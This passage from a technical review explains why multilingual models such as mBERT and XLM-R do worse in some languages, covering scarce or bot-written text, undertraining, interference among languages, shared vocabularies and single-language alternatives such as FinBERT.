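| Swahili | 60.1% | 70.8% | 10.7 |
| Urdu | 57.3% | 65.1% | 7.8 |

The two languages with small Wikipedias gained three to nine times as much as the others. Conneau and colleagues report that pretraining on the Swahili and Urdu Wikipedias worked about as well as no pretraining. They estimate that BERT usually needs at least a few hundred megabytes of text to learn a language. The Yoruba and Mongolian Wikipedias are well below that size.

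This is the best evidence that lack of text lowers quality, because these models contain no other languages that could affect the results. But web pages are a different kind of text from encyclopedia articles, and XNLI sentences may be closer to the web's style. The pattern was also less consistent when one model covered all seven languages. Web text then raised Swahili by 10.4 points but Urdu by 4.6, slightly less than it raised German.

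The web also has little text in some languages. Conneau and colleagues' collection holds 55.6 billion tokens of English but only 8 million of Oromo and 5 million of Assamese. Oromo has tens of millions of speakers, but its text comes to about 100 megabytes, below the estimated minimum.

### Articles written by bots

mBERT does poorly in Waray, another language of the Philippines, as it does in Cebuano. It scored 78.0 in Waray, against 94.9 for an older system without a pretrained model, although Waray's Wikipedia is in the same size band as those of Danish and Greek. The other languages in that band averaged about 92 with mBERT. In Cebuano, mBERT scored 72.4, against 96.3 for the older system. Cebuano accounts for most of mBERT's shortfall in its group, since the other five languages average 86.6 with mBERT and 87.7 with the older system.

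*How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that bots wrote 99% of the articles in the Cebuano Wikipedia and 90% of those in the Waray one. The study ran every Wikipedia except the English one through cleaning steps that developers normally reserve for messy web text. These steps deleted characters from scripts that the language doesn't use, then duplicate articles, and finally near-duplicates (a similarity above 0.85, where 1 means the same text).

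Near-duplicates were by far the biggest problem. In the Pangasinan Wikipedia, for example, the articles on several Philippine regions use the same sentences and change only the name, the population and the area. Removing near-duplicates cut 28% of all non-English Wikipedia articles but only 8% of the characters, because these articles tend to be short. The Cebuano Wikipedia lost 80% of its 6.1 million articles. Wikipedias with a larger share of bot-written articles tended to lose a larger share of their articles in this step (a correlation of 0.63).

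Small Wikipedias had other faults. The Yoruba one lost almost 60% of its articles when exact duplicates were removed, and many of those duplicates contained only the word for "Reference". Earlier work cited by Tatariya and colleagues found that non-native speakers seem to have written much of the Yoruba Wikipedia, leaving out necessary accents. So mBERT had less useful Yoruba text than its 10 MB suggests. But small Wikipedias aren't always poor. Of the languages with the fewest resources, 113 have Wikipedias in the best of the study's four quality classes, while Arabic is in the second class and Swedish in the third.

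Swedish also shows that bot-written articles can't be the only explanation. Bots wrote an estimated 68% of its Wikipedia, yet mBERT scored 95.4 in Swedish, above the older system. Swedish may differ from Cebuano because people have written more articles in it. Some 800,000 of its 2.6 million articles are not by bots, compared with about 60,000 in Cebuano by the same calculation.

This evidence is all correlational, and the test sentences for Cebuano come from the same bot-filled Wikipedia. Tatariya and colleagues therefore also trained two small single-language models in each of 50 languages, one on raw text and one on cleaned text, and had them sort texts by topic. Most scores changed by less than 5 points in either direction. Cebuano improved by 12%, the largest gain. Acehnese, which had only 13,000 articles, lost 12 points after the cleaning removed more than half of them.

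Another set of models was trained on Wikipedias cut to the same size as the cleaned ones by removing articles at random. These models did substantially worse on average, most clearly in the lower quality classes. So removing ordinary text did harm, while the text removed by cleaning had contributed very little.

The experiment closest to mBERT used two multilingual models of about 100 million parameters, trained on the 100 Wikipedias with the most articles. On a reading comprehension test, cleaning the text mostly changed scores by less than 5 points, and gains were more common among languages with low-quality Wikipedias than among those with high-quality ones. On XNLI, cleaning slightly lowered scores in all but two languages, by at most 3 points. Bot articles therefore seem mainly to make a Wikipedia look larger than it is, and deleting them does not make up for the lack of useful text.

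### Too little training on each language

Rönnqvist and colleagues, the Turku researchers who ran the Finnish cloze test, had another explanation. They believed that mBERT did badly because it was undertrained, since each language got only about a hundredth of the data and training effort. They thought it unlikely that being multilingual was the cause. They pointed to the model's tendency to copy nearby text. They guessed that a model in training first produces gibberish, then learns to copy, and only later learns to write something new. They did not test this explanation.

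The figure of a hundredth is about right for Finnish but not for every language. Applying mBERT's flattened training mix to Wu and Dredze's size groups gives English roughly 13% of the training, Finnish 1.2% and Yoruba 0.06%. Extra training would probably not help Yoruba much, because the small Yoruba and Mongolian models that Wu and Dredze trained soon began to memorise the text. Undertraining is therefore a more plausible explanation for Finnish or German than for the languages at the bottom of the survey.

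A year later, the Turku group built a single BERT for Finnish and English, described in *Towards Fully Bilingual Deep Language Modeling* (Chang, Pyysalo and colleagues, 2020). It had twelve layers, like mBERT, English BERT and the Finnish model, FinBERT. It trained for a million steps, as FinBERT had, but divided them evenly between the two languages, so it processed only about half as many Finnish examples. Its vocabulary had 80,000 entries, the sum of English BERT's 30,000 and FinBERT's 50,000.

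| Finnish test | FinBERT | Bilingual model | mBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 98.2 | 98.1 | 97.0 |
| Names in news | 92.4 | 92.2 | 90.3 |
| Names in Wikipedia text | 81.5 | 81.1 | 76.2 |
| Parsing | 93.6 | 93.2 | 88.0 |
| Topics of news articles | 91.7 | 91.4 | 90.3 |
| Topics of forum posts | 82.5 | 81.4 | 76.5 |
| Average of all ten scores | 92.3 | 92.0 | 88.9 |

The average also includes four scores from other collections of Finnish sentences. The bilingual model closed 91% of the gap between mBERT and FinBERT. In English, it tied with the original BERT, both averaging 79.6 on eight tasks.

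The comparison with FinBERT is fairly well controlled, since both models used the same Finnish text. The bilingual model scored about 0.3 points lower, despite having half as much Finnish training and sharing its layers with an unrelated language. The comparison with mBERT is much looser. The bilingual model had about 30 times as much Finnish text, including news and forum posts, as well as a larger Finnish vocabulary and 102 fewer languages. Its success fits the view of Rönnqvist and colleagues that multilinguality as such isn't to blame. It equally fits the view that mBERT had too little Finnish text, or that a model of this size can handle two languages but not 104. All of these scores come from fine-tuned tasks, so they don't show whether the bilingual model would also avoid mBERT's error of producing full stops in place of Finnish nouns.

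Other evidence of undertraining comes from an older Facebook model, XLM, which also covered 100 languages. Its developers ended training when its predictions of hidden words stopped improving. Conneau and colleagues found that scores on other tasks keep rising if training continues past that point. By training longer, and with a better implementation, they raised the average on XNLI from 71.3% to more than 75%. They concluded that both XLM and mBERT were undertuned. But the gain comes from both changes and is averaged over 15 languages, so it can't show that languages with a small share of the training lost the most from stopping early.

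### How many languages fit in one model

When two languages in a shared model have something in common, such as word order or borrowed words, training examples from one can improve the model in the other. When the languages conflict, their examples push the same parameters in different directions, and the resulting values may suit neither language. Researchers call this negative interference. A model with few parameters has less room to keep conflicting patterns apart, so quality in each language can fall as the number of languages rises. Conneau and colleagues named this decline the curse of multilinguality.

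Conneau and colleagues trained BERT-sized models on the Wikipedias of 7, 15, 30, 60 and 100 languages and tested each model on the same seven languages. Scores improved between 7 and 15 languages, especially in Swahili and Urdu, then fell in all seven as more languages were added. Average accuracy was 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100. They then made the models wider, using 960 numbers per token instead of 768 for 30 languages, and 1,152 for 100. The wider 30-language model caught up with the 7-language one. The 100-language model still lagged, which they attributed to all the models having the same vocabulary size of 150,000 entries.

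This design is flawed as a measure of lack of room. With a fixed number of training steps, a model with more languages also gets less training in each, so the drop could come from undertraining. Pfeiffer, Goyal and colleagues (2022) separated the two effects in *Lifting the Curse of Multilinguality by Pre-training Modular Transformers* by training two series of models on 13, 30, 60 and 75 languages. In one series, every model trained for 125,000 steps. In the other, models with more languages trained for longer, up to 269,000 steps, so that each of the original 13 languages supplied the same number of examples to every model.

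Scores dropped in both series, on predicting hidden words and on fine-tuned tasks, so undertraining can't be the only cause. Pfeiffer and colleagues also tried a model with 270 million shared parameters and another 7 million for each language, placed in small modules in every layer. Each sentence passes only through the modules for one language, so adding languages doesn't increase the computation per sentence. As the number of languages grew, this model's quality held steady, and in some languages it improved. That is strong evidence that languages interfere with each other in the shared parameters, and the strongest reason to doubt that more training alone would have fixed mBERT.

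Wang, Lipton and Tsvetkov (2020), in *On Negative Interference in Multilingual Models*, found that interference hurts languages with little text as well as those with a lot. Languages with little text were once commonly thought to benefit from being trained with others. Wang and colleagues also found that some parameters come to serve one particular language even though the design shares them all, and they suspect this is a cause of the interference.

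### Larger models and more languages

Many of these experiments used models with a few hundred million parameters at most. *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2023) used models with up to 45 million, and warns that larger models are less likely to run out of capacity, but that enlarging a multilingual model until it has enough capacity for all its languages quickly becomes impractical. More recent work on larger models suggests that the model doesn't need to grow that much.

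Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, made 774 training runs with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters and data in more than 400 languages. To describe how the loss in a language depends on the number of languages *K*, they fitted the formula

L = L∞ + A × K^0.11 / N^α + B × K^(−0.04) / D^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of text per language, and L∞ is the loss that no model could get below. The other letters are constants set by the fit. The middle term is the loss due to limited model size. Its exponent on the number of languages is positive (0.11), so the term grows as languages are added. The last term is the loss due to limited text. Its exponent on the number of languages is negative, so each language needs slightly less text of its own when others are present.

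Longpre and colleagues calculated how many more parameters and how much more text a model needs to add languages without performing worse on any existing one. Supporting four times as many languages takes 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the text. The other rows in this table come from the same formula.

| Languages | Parameters | Total text | Text per language | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
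| 2 times as many | × 1.2 | × 1.7 | 83% | × 2 |
| 4 times as many | × 1.4 | × 2.7 | 68% | × 4 |
| 10 times as many | × 1.7 | × 5.3 | 53% | × 9 |
| 100 times as many | × 3 | × 28 | 28% | × 87 |

By this formula, a model for 100 languages should be about three times as large as a model for one. mBERT's layers are the same size as English BERT's, so they would be about a third of the size they should be. This is only a rough estimate, because the formula assumes that every language gets an equal share of the training and that no text repeats, and neither is true of mBERT. The text requirement matters at least as much. Each language needs 28% of the text that its own model would need, and Yoruba has far less than that.

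The same study trained models on pairs of languages to see which help each other. Languages that share a script interfered with each other less than languages that don't. Urdu and Pashto did badly when paired with any other language that Longpre and colleagues tried. English helped other languages the most but suffered the most from sharing a model, since it gains less from them than they gain from it. This may partly explain why mBERT fell so far behind in English in the survey, which lack of text can't explain.

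Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, found that adding languages hardly reduced quality in each language. They trained left-to-right models of 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 40% of them English, and raised the number of languages from 25 to 400. When the other languages appeared in proportion to how much text they have, the loss in English was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages, and the loss in the other languages also held steady.

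The result depends on how the languages are mixed. Strongly boosting small languages, by flattening the mixture roughly as much as XLM-R did, raised the loss in the other languages by up to 0.1, or about 10% in perplexity. Part of that rise came from giving the other languages less text, and it was smaller when their amount of text was kept constant. Foroutan and colleagues attribute the rest to the model seeing the noisy text of the smallest languages too often.

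The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Longpre and colleagues gave every language the same share of training, so each new language took as much as any other. In the natural mixture used by Foroutan and colleagues, the languages after the first 25 are rarer and add very little text, so a model can include them with little extra training but won't necessarily learn much of them. The number of languages a model supports is not very informative unless one also knows how much training each one got.

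Another way to give each language more room is to divide the languages among several models. In *Breaking the Curse of Multilinguality with Cross-lingual Expert Language Models* (2024), models trained on related languages did better than models trained on one language.

### What changed with XLM-R

XLM-R changed several things at once. It covered 100 languages, like the models that did badly in the experiment above, but it was trained for longer and on web text, with a larger vocabulary and a mix that gave more weight to small languages. Conneau and colleagues released it in two sizes. This table gives accuracy on XNLI after fine-tuning on English examples only.

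| Model | Parameters | English | Swahili | Urdu | Average of 15 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 178 million | 82.1% | 50.4% | 58.0% | 66.3% |
| XLM-R, smaller | 270 million | 85.8% | 66.5% | 68.3% | 76.2% |
| XLM-R, larger | 550 million | 89.1% | 73.9% | 73.8% | 80.9% |

mBERT and the smaller XLM-R differ in several ways, so the difference in their scores can't be credited to any one change. The smaller and larger XLM-R models share the same text and vocabulary and differ mainly in size, which makes them easier to compare. The larger model scored 3.3 points higher in English, 5.5 in Urdu and 7.4 in Swahili, so the added size helped languages with less text more, at least on this test. The gap between English and Swahili shrank from 32 points in mBERT to 15 in the larger XLM-R. Some of those 15 points come from the test itself, which uses labelled examples in English to train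 the models.

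## How does a shared vocabulary disadvantage some languages?

All the languages in a multilingual model share one vocabulary, which has 250,000 entries in XLM-R and about half as many in mBERT. Most of the entries go to languages with a lot of text. As a result, mBERT splits Finnish into almost two pieces per word and leaves most English words whole. Experiments that swap the vocabulary but keep the training text the same suggest that the vocabulary accounts for between a fifth and two fifths of mBERT's shortfall on fine-tuned tasks, although the share varies a lot from task to task.

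### Counting strings in a pooled text

Byte-pair encoding is a common way to build a subword vocabulary. As described in *Tokenization Impacts Multilingual Language Modeling* (Limisiewicz, Balhar and Mareček, 2023), it starts with a list of single characters. It finds the two neighbouring units that occur together most often in the training text, say "t" and "h", and adds "th" to the list. It then treats "th" as one unit, so the next merge might produce "the". It stops when the list reaches a size the developers chose in advance. mBERT's method, WordPiece, also merges units but uses a slightly different rule to choose the pair. XLM-R's method, Unigram, starts with a huge list of strings and repeatedly drops the ones that contribute least to the probability of the text.

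All three methods work on the pooled text, regardless of which language a string came from. In mBERT's training mixture, English has roughly 13% of the text and Finnish 1.2%. Suppose a Finnish word appears 50 times per million words of Finnish, and an English word 5 times per million words of English (both figures are invented). In a million words of the mixture, the Finnish word appears 0.6 times and the English word 0.65 times, so the English word ranks higher although it is ten times rarer in its own language. To rank equally with an English word, a Yoruba word would have to be around 200 times as common in Yoruba as the English word is in English.

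Finnish is also at a disadvantage because its nouns have some fifteen cases. Occurrences of the word for "house" are spread over "talo", "talossa", "talosta" and many more forms, so each form has a smaller count.

*Exploring BERT's Vocabulary* (Ács, 2019) examines the 119,547 entries in mBERT's vocabulary. Single characters take up 19,994 of them, because each of 9,997 characters has one entry for the start of a word and another for later positions. Only 370 entries are in Thai script and 705 in Georgian. Some entries are words that are common in Wikipedia but rare elsewhere. The 20 longest include the Dutch for "edit history" and the Swedish for "main drainage basin" and "annual mean temperature". The Swedish ones probably come from the bot-written articles that make up much of Swedish Wikipedia.

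When a word isn't in mBERT's vocabulary, the tokenizer splits it into the longest entries that fit. The Hungarian "elvégezhetitek" ("you can carry it out") becomes "el", "vé", "ge", "zhet", "ite" and "k". A linguist would divide it into "el", "végez", "het" and "itek", where "végez" is the verb and "het" means "can". mBERT spreads the verb over three pieces and joins its last letter to "het", so most of the pieces aren't units of meaning.

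### Finnish under two vocabularies

Virtanen, Kanerva and colleagues in Turku measured the effect on Finnish when they built FinBERT. In *Multilingual is not enough* (2019), they used each model's vocabulary to split a random 1% of the words and punctuation marks in the English and Finnish Wikipedias.

| Text | Vocabulary | Entries | Pieces per word or punctuation mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English BERT | 30,000 | 1.14 |
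| English | mBERT | 120,000 | 1.16 |
| Finnish | FinBERT | 50,000 | 1.43 |
| Finnish | mBERT | 120,000 | 1.97 |

English loses almost nothing by sharing a vocabulary with other languages. With mBERT's vocabulary, Finnish needs 0.81 more pieces per word than English. A Finnish-only vocabulary with fewer than half as many entries as mBERT's reduces that gap by 0.54 pieces, or two thirds. The remaining third presumably comes from Finnish itself, which has long compounds and many word forms.

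One of the paper's example sentences is "Suomessa vaihtuu kesän aikana sekä pääministeri että valtiovarainministeri." It means that both the prime minister and the finance minister of Finland will change during the summer. FinBERT's vocabulary cuts it into 10 pieces and mBERT's into 19. The difference comes from four words:

| Word | Meaning | FinBERT | mBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| vaihtuu | changes | vaihtuu | vai + htuu |
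| kesän | of the summer | kesän | kes + än |
| pääministeri | prime minister | pääministeri | p + ää + minister + i |
| valtiovarainministeri | finance minister | valtiovarain + ministeri | valt + io + vara + in + minister + i |

mBERT does have whole entries for "sekä" and "että" ("both" and "and"), "aikana" ("during") and "Suomessa" ("in Finland"). This matches what the Turku researchers noticed in its answers, which were good for function words and bad for long content words.

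Words in some languages are split into more pieces than Finnish words. Across 54 languages, Ács found a range from 1.16 pieces per word in Galician to 2.85 in Telugu. These figures are only roughly comparable because the annotated texts divide words differently. The Japanese texts, for example, count an inflection as a separate word, unlike the Korean ones.

Counting how many of mBERT's vocabulary entries occur in a language's text can overstate the language's share, because an entry counts even if it occurs only once, perhaps in a foreign name. Wu and Dredze found 51% of the entries in the Afrikaans Wikipedia, 49% in the Latvian, 37% in the Mongolian and 26% in the Yoruba, but many of these entries are rare in the language. The Yoruba text has about 0.9 million tokens, so its 29,300 entries occur about 30 times each on average, and most must occur far less often. Entries in a vocabulary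 built from one of these Wikipedias alone occurred much more often.

A vocabulary built for a single language can also be too large for the amount of text available in that language. Wu and Dredze's Yoruba model scored 72.6 on named entity recognition with a 30,000-entry vocabulary and 80.2 with 10,000 entries, close to mBERT's 80.5. The same reduction lowered the Mongolian score from 56.2 to 41.7, so a smaller vocabulary is not always better.

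### More pieces, more guesses

To fill a blank with the Finnish word "pääministeri", FinBERT has to predict one token correctly, while mBERT has to predict four at once, which is why mBERT can produce pieces that don't form a word.

Splitting also makes it unclear how many blanks a question should have. "Hamburg" is one entry in mBERT's vocabulary, but the French "Hambourg" is split into "Ham" and "bourg". If a French question about someone's birthplace has one blank, the model cannot answer "Hambourg", and if it has two, the model cannot answer with any city that is a single entry. The question writer must know how many entries the answer takes or try several lengths, as X-FACTR does.

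Kassner and colleagues tried several lengths too. They put each candidate in the version of the question with one blank per piece, and scored it by averaging the log-probabilities of its pieces. Suppose "Paris" gets 10% in the one-blank version, while "Ham" gets 30% and "bourg" 20% in the two-blank version. Multiplying the two probabilities gives "Hambourg" 6%, so Paris wins. Averaging their logarithms gives it the equivalent of 24%, so Hambourg wins. Neither rule is neutral between short and long answers, so the way the vocabulary splits each name affects which city wins. For answers of more than one piece, mBERT was right 17% of the time when it chose from a list of candidates and 3% when it did not.

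Limisiewicz and colleagues found that a better vocabulary lowered the score for predicting hidden tokens. They trained small masked models on the same text in 20 languages, with vocabularies of 120,000 entries built in three ways. In the third method, "averaged", they built a vocabulary for each language separately, averaged the probabilities of the entries and kept the most probable.

| Method | Characters per token | Mean reciprocal rank on hidden tokens | Tagging parts of speech |
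|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram | 2.89 | 52.6 | 54.0 |
| Averaged | 3.23 | 44.8 | 66.5 |
| Byte-pair encoding | 3.43 | 40.5 | 67.3 |

The vocabulary with the shortest pieces did best at predicting hidden tokens but far worse on tagging. Short pieces are easier to guess, and when a language uses fewer vocabulary entries, the model has fewer plausible choices. A model can therefore seem good at filling blanks in a language because its vocabulary splits that language's words badly, which is another reason to score whole words.

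In an experiment with six languages, Limisiewicz and colleagues also gave each language 20,000 vocabulary entries that it shared with no other. That model was slightly better than the others at predicting hidden tokens and at tagging, perhaps because a single entry such as "a" no longer had to represent both an English article and a Spanish preposition. But it was much worse at matching sentences with their translations (15% against 26% for Unigram), since names no longer had the same entry in different languages. A shared vocabulary therefore also helps, mainly in tasks that involve more than one language.

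### Swapping the vocabulary

FinBERT differs from mBERT in its vocabulary, its training text and its number of languages, so comparing the two cannot show the effect of vocabulary alone. To isolate that effect, Rust, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is Your Tokenizer?*, trained two new BERT models on the Wikipedia of each of five languages, Arabic, Finnish, Indonesian, Korean and Turkish. One model used the vocabulary of an existing single-language model and the other used mBERT's.

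They did something similar with mBERT itself, keeping its layers fixed and training a new lookup table for the language's own vocabulary. Because the extra training alone might help, they also retrained the table with mBERT's original vocabulary for comparison. They then fine-tuned all the models on five tasks.

Models scored better with a language's own vocabulary in 38 of 48 comparisons. The table shows the average gains in points across Arabic, Finnish, Korean and Turkish, calculated from the paper's results. It leaves out Indonesian because the existing single-language model was worse than mBERT on most tasks, so there was little shortfall to explain.

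| Task | mBERT's shortfall against existing single-language models | Gain from own vocabulary in new single-language models | Gain from own vocabulary in mBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Sentiment of reviews (no Finnish data) | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Answering questions | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Parsing | 3.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Parts of speech | 1.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 2.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

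On average, the vocabulary accounts for about 40% of the shortfall judging by the new single-language models, and about 20% judging by mBERT. These figures are rough because they average several kinds of score. The vocabulary explains most of the gap in question answering, at least in the single-language models, and very little of the gap in parsing.

Rust and colleagues give the vocabulary more weight. They concluded that it matters about as much as the amount of training text, partly because better scores correlated about as strongly with a drop in pieces per word as with an increase in text. But that comparison pools models that differ in several ways, so the direct vocabulary swaps are better evidence.

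Finnish parsing shows what is left over. mBERT scored 88.7. The model trained only on the Finnish Wikipedia, still with mBERT's vocabulary, scored 91.5. Switching that model to the Finnish vocabulary changed nothing, and it scored 91.5 again. FinBERT, which had about 30 times as much Finnish text, scored 94.4. So about half of the 5.7-point gap disappeared when the model had only Finnish to learn, and the other half when it had more text. (The new Finnish models also hid whole words during training, which mBERT did not, so the first half may not be entirely due to dropping the other languages.)

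All of these scores come from fine-tuned models. The vocabulary may matter more for filling in blanks, because the model must predict every piece of the missing word. Virtanen and colleagues' tagger represents each word by its first piece only. Rust and colleagues did not test their models on filling in blanks, so it is unknown how much of the gap in cloze scores comes from the vocabulary.

Some of the harm from sharing a model has little to do with the vocabulary. The *ATLAS* study found that languages with different scripts interfere with each other more, but its vocabulary covered over 400 languages and had few entries for most of them. To test whether this was the reason, von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (*Alignment without Transfer*, 2026) trained 39 left-to-right models with 64,000-entry vocabularies. One vocabulary copied the *ATLAS* approach, and another divided its entries fairly among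 five languages. They paired English with each of German, French, Arabic and Chinese, and compared each pair's model with a single-language model that had processed the same amount of text in that language.

The fairer vocabulary made the models' internal representations of a sentence and its translation much more alike in the early and middle layers, but it barely changed how much the second language gained or lost from sharing a model with English. Whichever vocabulary the model used, French gained a little, while Arabic and Chinese, which use different scripts from English, lost. A fair vocabulary may still improve a model's Arabic, since each comparison was between models with the same vocabulary and so didn't measure that effect.

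### A million entries

If the list is too short for a hundred languages, one answer is a longer list. XLM-R's 250,000 entries come to about 2,500 per language, not counting shared ones. Liang, Gonen and colleagues (2023), in *XLM-V*, built a vocabulary four times the size by extending a method from Chung, Garrette and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Multilingual Models with Language-Clustered Vocabularies*. It has four steps:

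1. Build a separate vocabulary of 30,000 entries for each language.
2. Sort the languages into eight groups according to how similar these vocabularies are.
3. Give each group a share of the million places, based on how many its languages need to represent their text well, and build one vocabulary per group.
4. Merge the eight lists, which leaves 901,629 different entries.

The third step matters because a group with few languages can still need many vocabulary entries. Chinese and Japanese form their own group, which got 28,593 entries under the older method and 102,722 under the new one.

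To isolate the effect of the vocabulary, Liang and colleagues trained the same twelve-layer masked model with several vocabularies, on the same text and for the same number of steps. On XNLI, the model with their new million-entry vocabulary scored 1.3 points higher than the one whose vocabulary was built with XLM-R's method, and 1.1 points higher than the one whose vocabulary was built with Chung's. Since all three vocabularies are about the same size, the gain comes from how the new method allocates entries.

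The fully trained model, XLM-V, scored an average of 3.5 points higher than XLM-R across seven tasks. All the models learned the tasks from English examples only.

| Test | XLM-R | XLM-V |
|---|---|---|
| XNLI, 15 languages | 74.9 | 76.0 |
| Names in Wikipedia text | 61.3 | 64.7 |
| XNLI in ten indigenous languages of the Americas | 39.6 | 45.4 |
| Names in ten African languages | 20.9 | 32.1 |

The largest gains are in languages with little text, but the new vocabulary may not be the only cause. XLM-V has 3.3 times as many parameters as XLM-R, nearly all of them in the lookup table. It may also have trained on languages that XLM-R did not, since its text covers 116 languages and XLM-R's covers 100. Among the indigenous languages, Quechua gained 18 points and Guaraní 17, while the other eight gained less than 3 on average. Quechua and Guaraní are also the only two of the ten on the list of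 languages used to build the vocabulary, so XLM-V had probably trained on some text in them. But the new vocabulary also shortened sentences most in these two languages, as one would expect if the old one had split them into too many pieces.

A vocabulary of 1.5 million entries did worse than one of a million. Liang and colleagues think the additional entries are too rare for the model to learn well. A larger vocabulary also slows training, because the model has to calculate a score for every entry at each blank. Each training step took 2.5 times as long with a million entries as with 250,000.

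A language needs its own entries in the shared vocabulary and enough training text for the model to learn to use them, so small languages can suffer even when the vocabulary's total size stays the same. Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, trained 123 left-to-right models with 54 different ways of splitting text. Leaving a language out of the text used to build the vocabulary raised its loss in all 31 languages tested, and the choice of vocabulary mattered most for languages with the least training text. But giving small languages a larger share of the vocabulary-building text than of the training text also raised their loss, especially when the models were trained on repeated text. Sixteen of the 54 vocabularies were best for at least one language, so no single vocabulary was best for all of them.

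### Adding a new language to mBERT

Developers can also extend an existing model's vocabulary, which takes much less compute than training a new model. In *Effective vocabulary expansion of multilingual language models for extremely low-resource languages*, Zheng (2026) did this for seven languages that mBERT doesn't cover, including Maltese, Manx, Northern Sami and Amharic. For each language, Zheng built a vocabulary of 30,000 entries from web text. Between 21,000 and 26,000 of the entries in each were missing from mBERT's vocabulary.

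Each new entry needs 768 numbers in the lookup table. Usually they start out random, and the model has to learn them from scratch. Zheng started them closer to a sensible value, using English as a guide:

- A simple program learns a vector for each word in English and in the new language, based on the words that appear around it.
- A small bilingual dictionary lines up the two sets of vectors, so that words with similar meanings end up close together. For a word piece, the program adds up the vectors of the letter sequences in it.
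- For each new entry, the program finds the ten most similar English entries in mBERT's vocabulary and averages their 768 numbers, giving each one a weight proportional to exp(similarity / 0.1).

Dividing by 0.1 makes the closest matches count for much more than the rest. For example, if the Maltese word "kelb" ("dog") had just three English neighbours, "dog" at 0.7, "cat" at 0.6 and "horse" at 0.5, their weights would be 67%, 24% and 9%, so the new entry would start out close to "dog". Zheng then continued mBERT's masked training on text in the new language for about 500,000 steps.

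| Model | Parts of speech (7 languages) | Names (5 languages) |
|---|---|---|
| mBERT as released | 21.1 | 22.6 |
| New entries with random starting values, further training | 53.6 | 41.0 |
| New entries with starting values from English, further training | 54.2 | 43.6 |

mBERT as released scored zero at finding names in Amharic and Sinhala, probably because its vocabulary lacks most of their letters and the program replaces such words with a symbol for "unknown". New entries are essential in these cases, because no amount of further training would let the model tell the words apart. For the other languages, it's hard to say how much of the gain came from the new entries, since Zheng did not try further training with the old vocabulary.

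The English starting values raised scores much less, by 0.5 points for tagging parts of speech and 2.6 for finding names. They helped most with finding names in Maltese, where the score rose from 56.2 to 62.9. In Amharic and Sinhala, they slightly lowered part-of-speech scores. Zheng suggests that the dictionaries for these two languages, with about 800 and 200 word pairs, were too small to line up the vectors properly.

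## When does a model trained on one language do better?

Zheng's method adapts mBERT to languages it wasn't trained on. In 2019, Virtanen and colleagues instead trained a new model, FinBERT, on Finnish alone. Although mBERT's training data included Finnish, FinBERT beat it at tagging, parsing, finding names and sorting texts by topic.

FinBERT's better results may not come from single-language training alone. It had about 30 times as much text as the Finnish Wikipedia holds, so the comparison changes both the amount of text and the number of languages.

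### FinBERT and its 3.3 billion tokens

Virtanen and colleagues began with 13.5 billion tokens of Finnish from news, an online forum and the web. They removed three quarters of it, including duplicates, machine translations and pages with too many digits or foreign letters. Just over half of the remaining 3.3 billion tokens were forum posts.

mBERT lost to more than FinBERT. On the largest Finnish treebank, the best entry in a 2018 parsing contest scored 88.7, mBERT 86.3 and FinBERT 91.9. (The score is the percentage of words that the parser links to the correct other word with the correct relation.) On names in Wikipedia articles, a tagger built on hand-written rules scored 79.9, ahead of mBERT (76.2) though behind FinBERT (81.5). For these tasks, then, the multilingual model gave Finnish developers no reason to replace what they already had.

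The size of FinBERT's lead depended on how many labelled examples the models had for fine-tuning. The table gives the percentage of texts that each model assigned to the correct topic out of ten.

| Labelled examples | News, FinBERT | News, mBERT | Forum posts, FinBERT | Forum posts, mBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 88.0 | 83.2 | 75.0 | 45.3 |
| 10,000 | 90.6 | 88.4 | 79.2 | 67.9 |
| 100,000 | 91.7 | 90.3 | 82.5 | 76.5 |

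With 1,000 forum posts, mBERT did slightly worse than fastText (47.7%), a simple classifier that works from word vectors, and its score varied widely from run to run. It trailed FinBERT by 30 points with 1,000 posts and by 6 with 100,000. So a developer with a hundred examples per topic gains far more from a Finnish model than a developer with ten thousand does.

The forum gap also reflects the kind of text each model trained on, which has little to do with the number of languages. mBERT learned Finnish from Wikipedia, while FinBERT had trained on 1.7 billion tokens of online discussion (though not from the site that the test posts came from). The gap is much smaller on news, which is closer to Wikipedia in style. Virtanen and colleagues concluded that pretraining text should match the kind of text a model will work on. A multilingual model with Finnish forum posts in its training text might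 have closed part of the gap too.

### The same Wikipedia, one language at a time

Pyysalo and colleagues compared mBERT with single-language models trained on similar text. They trained 42 of these models, called WikiBERT, each on one language's Wikipedia, the same source mBERT had used. They then fine-tuned mBERT and each WikiBERT model as parsers on the same treebanks.

The average score was 86.6 for the WikiBERT models and 86.1 for mBERT. That is a small difference, and it hides a lot of variation. WikiBERT was ahead in 28 of the 42 languages, but in 19 languages the two were within half a point of each other, which could easily be noise. Grouping the published scores by the size of each Wikipedia shows where the gains were:

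| Tokens in the Wikipedia | Languages | WikiBERT ahead in | Average gain over mBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 million | 11 | 6 | 0.0 |
| 50 to 100 million | 12 | 7 | +0.6 |
| 100 to 500 million | 12 | 11 | +1.1 |
| Over 500 million | 7 | 4 | +0.2 |

Pyysalo and colleagues tentatively suggested that a dedicated model helps most for languages with between 100 million and a billion tokens of text. In these figures, the gains are mostly in the lower half of that range. A language with less text may not have enough to train its own model, while mBERT had probably trained enough on languages with more text to parse them well.

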